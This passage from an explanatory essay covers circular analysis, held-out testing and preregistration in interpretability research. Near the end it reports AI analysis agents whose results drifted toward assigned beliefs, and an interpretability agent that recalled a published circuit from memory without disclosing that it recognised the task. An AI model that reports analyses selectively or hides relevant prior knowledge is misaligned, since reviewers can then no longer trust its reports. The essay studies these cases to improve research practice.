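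Selection is harmless when it is independent of the result being tested. The knockoff study described earlier tested the 512 latents with the highest average activation, a choice that did not use the sentiment labels. But Kriegeskorte and colleagues warn that two comparisons can look unrelated and still be linked by the design of the experiment.

Dividing units into groups can also be circular. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* gives the example of neuroscientists who find no overall change in firing after some manipulation. They then divide the neurons by their earlier activity and find that the quiet ones became more active. Some of those neurons had looked quiet only by chance, so the group's measured activity would probably have risen even if the manipulation had no effect. A researcher who compares latents before and after fine-tuning could make the same mistake if she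 uses different texts for the two measurements. She can largely avoid it by using the same texts, because chance in the choice of texts then affects both measurements equally. Neuroscientists can't avoid it by repeating a stimulus, because a brain does not respond identically to the same stimulus twice.

### What to hold out

*Is political ideology correlated with brain structure?* shows how a held-out split works. The researchers searched the whole brain in half of their scans and found, among other things, a negative correlation between social ideology and the volume of the anterior cingulate cortex. They registered this correlation as a prediction, along with a detailed analysis plan, before analysing the other half. The correlation did not replicate in that half or in the full dataset.

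Splitting the data removes the bias that comes from choosing and measuring on the same examples, but it doesn't remove a bias that both halves share, as with the Quora questions and BERT's neuron 221. Likewise, new prompts about "the keys" would not show why GPT-2 fails on them. All paraphrases of a request should also go in the same half.

The data a researcher needs to hold out depend on her claim. Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues agreed that claims about a population require data from new people, while claims about the people already studied require only new data from those people. A trained network corresponds to one person, and prompts correspond to runs in the scanner, so even a million held-out prompts are evidence about only one network.

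| What the researcher holds out | What success on it supports | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the same source | The effect is not sampling luck | The source may be unusual |
| Prompts with new names or templates | The method did not just memorise the old ones | The network may not use the part in question |
| A dataset from another source | The finding applies to more than one kind of text | The datasets may share a bias |
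| A new random seed for the SAE or search | The result does not depend on one run of the method | A random dictionary might do as well |
| Networks trained from other seeds | This kind of training tends to produce the structure | Other architectures may differ |
| Other models | The structure is more general | The models may have similar training data |

The direction in GPT-2's MLP block shows that success with new names and templates is not enough. Filan and colleagues trained five networks for each condition in their main tests, so their sample size for claims about dropout's effect on modularity was five, however many neurons each network had. Researchers who study large language models usually can't afford to train even a second copy.

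Testing on another dataset takes little effort and can be very informative. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) re-examined a head in Pythia-160M that earlier researchers had labelled a "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. On 150 examples from a large, general text collection, the previous token received the most attention only 42 percent of the time. The head may well behave as described on the original prompts, but the label suggests a more general role.

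A held-out set also loses its value with repeated use. If the politeness researcher tests a direction, dislikes the result, changes the layer and tests again, she is choosing layers with her test data. If there were no real effect and she made 20 independent attempts at the 0.05 level, she would have a 64 percent chance of at least one false positive. Researchers studying a language model can often write or generate a fresh test set, but they have to recognize when they need one.

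### Preregistration

*Lessons from a catalogue of 6674 brain recordings* describes how researchers can alternate between "preliminary" plots and "preliminary" tests for months until they lose track of which came first. A preregistration is a dated public record of the hypotheses and planned analyses, made before the researcher sees the results. Readers can use it to see which results came from planned analyses, and the researcher can still explore the data and change the plan.

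Mahale's study of 15,840 circuit specifications is a detailed example from interpretability. Before the main run, Mahale fixed the grid of analysis choices, the program that turned each circuit into a statement, and the rule for deciding each hypothesis. Under one such rule, Mahale would count the statements as unstable only if more than 20 percent of pairs disagreed and the whole confidence interval was above 20 percent. Mahale also drafted two abstracts beforehand, so that neither outcome could be presented as a surprise.

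Mahale recorded deviations in a file that allowed only additions, noting the date and whether each decision came before or after seeing the affected result. Mahale did not repair the scoring method that crashed. When some confidence intervals turned out to be unusable, Mahale published the estimates without intervals, because choosing a new method then would have been a response to the data. One hypothesis was that the discovered circuits' statements would disagree as often as those of random circuits. It failed, and the paper lists it as rejected.

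The plan did not prevent a poor choice of measure. Mahale had registered comparisons that pooled circuits of all sizes, and differences in size distorted three of them. One registered result passed its threshold overall but failed it at six of the ten circuit sizes. Mahale reports the planned result next to the breakdown by size and says that the planned result alone would mislead. The breakdown is more informative even though it was exploratory, so registration alone is not enough reason to trust one result over another.

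The plan was also partly informed by earlier results. Mahale had already run a six-search trial, which showed that some metrics would reject far more circuits than others, and disclosed this before fixing the plan. Such a trial is sensible because it can reveal a broken design with little effort. The plan for the replication on Pythia-160m also states what would count as a failure to replicate.

### Review after publication

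Preregistration covers one study at a time. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) want a system that keeps checking results after publication. They start with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third paper later found both explanations partly correct, but the two papers' methods differed too much for a direct comparison.

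They propose a public platform where researchers can post replications, failed attempts, partial results and criticism at any time. Much of this material already exists but is scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages. The community would turn practices that prove useful into written guidelines, and an auditing system would track which experiments and assumptions each claim depends on. Their first guidelines include testing on held-out distributions, running the method on null baselines, and evaluating random or complete sets of examples, including negative cases.

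Such a platform could help with forking paths, because a reader who sees one successful direction usually can't find out how many other people looked for one and gave up. It would work only if people posted their failures, which they now have little reason to do. Lan and colleagues call for a community effort to encourage participation, but their position paper does not test whether the system would work. They also don't want the guidelines to become a checklist that certifies a study as correct.

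### When AI agents run the search

AI agents can now explore many analyses quickly and cheaply. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) reports that this affected the conclusions in ordinary data analysis. Its four questions were about immigration and support for the welfare state, coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body mass, so it did not test interpretability.

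For each question, Miao and colleagues gave two groups of 20 agents the same data but opposite beliefs, each stated in a short paragraph. They told every agent to analyse the data rigorously and did not tell any agent to aim for a particular result. Each agent fitted ten statistical models in each of ten rounds and then chose one of the 100 to report. A run took about 15 minutes and cost $1.68.

The two groups reported systematically different results on all four questions. On immigration, the gap between them was 72 percent as large as the gap between human research teams with opposing views. A smaller gap remained when Miao and colleagues scrambled the data so that immigration had no relationship with attitudes. The groups' results were nearly identical in the first round but diverged as the agents decided what to try next. The choice of a final model widened the gap further. One agent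 took a negative association as evidence for its assigned belief, while an agent with the opposite belief saw nearly the same number and decided it needed to adjust for differences between countries. The politeness researcher did something similar when she reread only the forum posts.

Reviewers had trouble seeing any of this in the final reports. An AI reviewer found no major error in 137 of the 160 analyses. Human experts rated a sample of 40, and 31 of those passed with most of their raters. But the experts agreed only weakly with one another and judged structured summaries of the analyses, so their approval doesn't establish that all the analyses were equally good.

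Miao and colleagues propose a statistic called the m-value, which compares a reported result with the results of other acceptable analyses of the same data:

m = 2 × the smaller of (share of analyses with a result at least as high, share with a result at least as low)

They estimated these shares from 4,392 analyses agents had produced for the immigration question. About 13.5 percent of the results from human teams had m < 0.05, compared with the 5 percent expected if the teams had drawn at random from the agents' analyses. Miao and colleagues interpret such excesses as a sign of selective reporting, but people and agents may also prefer different methods. About a fifth of the human analyses used methods that none of the agents' analyses used. A low m-value means a result is unusual, and an analyst who notices a problem everyone else missed will also get an unusual result.

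Because agents leave their code behind, other people can look for the forks afterwards. Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng (2026), in *ForkSCOPE*, use language models to extract each decision from a collection of agents' scripts and reports, then group the decisions that answer the same question. Among other things, their system looks for "silent decisions", which appear in an agent's code but not in its report. They avoid a fixed list of choices because such lists miss a lot; in an earlier study of AI analysts that they describe, about a third of 1,120 recorded items did not fit the list. Their viewer hides how each option would change the result so that a reviewer can't judge a choice by its outcome. This work also concerns ordinary data analysis.

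Haklay and colleagues tested an interpretability agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the components of six published circuits and had it run experiments to work out what each component did. A judge model then compared its explanations with the published ones. The agent seemed competitive with the human experts, but a version that received a fixed set of results and could not run its own experiments did about as well.

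When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude directly, it could describe the Mary-and-John circuit from memory, including the positions of particular heads. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and most of its explanations did not use the original paper's terms, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect that it already knew the circuit. For other circuits, Claude could often guess a plausible mechanism without any experiments.

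To find out how much memory contributed, they mixed the experimental results with scrambled ones. Performance dropped sharply only when more than about 70 percent of the mixture was scrambled. The agent was therefore using the evidence to some extent, since memory alone would have kept performance high. The results are harder to interpret when less of the mixture was scrambled, because the agent may have been remembering the answer or detecting the real results despite the scrambled ones.

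A published circuit may be part of an agent's training data, so it can't serve as held-out data for that agent. A fairer test would use behaviours nobody has written about, or new networks built to run a known program.

### The case for unrestricted exploration

The people who warn about circular analysis also want researchers to explore, which addresses the objection that rules will discourage people from making discoveries by poking around. Kriegeskorte, Lindquist and colleagues considered whether the field should discourage exploration in favour of confirmation, and jointly answered "No!" One of them, Russell Poldrack, argued that restricting brain research to its current models and methods would virtually guarantee failure. His example was research on the resting brain, which began with exploratory methods and later confirmed many of its findings in other ways. *The Dead Salmons of AI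 Interpretability* likewise exempts exploratory work from its statistical framework.

Holding out data limits what a researcher can claim, but she can still explore the rest freely. It usually weakens the search only a little when she can generate another thousand prompts, but more when data are scarce. In the study of GPT-2's mistakes, the model failed on only 61 of the 300 prompts, and setting aside half of those failures would have made the search much weaker.

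A confirmatory test can come too early, because it relies on assumptions about how to measure the effect, and a young field often gets these wrong. For instance, someone who had preregistered the test of single attention heads from the dispute over DAS might have abandoned heads that other evidence had linked to the task. Lan and colleagues accept that interpretability benefited from a flexible start, but they think the field now has enough experience to begin setting standards. When a new idea fails a test, both the measure and the idea should be examined. Until the idea passes some test, it is still a hypothesis, and papers that cite it should describe it as one.

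Others would skip these tests and judge an explanation by whether it helps with a practical task, such as detecting harmful text or correcting a model's mistakes. This avoids some arguments about what a "true" explanation is. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is sympathetic to this approach but warns that it can also produce dead salmons if it has no null model or estimate of uncertainty. For example, 72 percent accuracy at classifying text is weak evidence that a latent is useful if the best latent from a dictionary with random directions reaches 69 percent. If a researcher tries thousands of latents on a benchmark and reports the best score, that score is as circular as the correlations that Vul and colleagues criticised. She needs to test the chosen latent on new examples to find out how useful it is.
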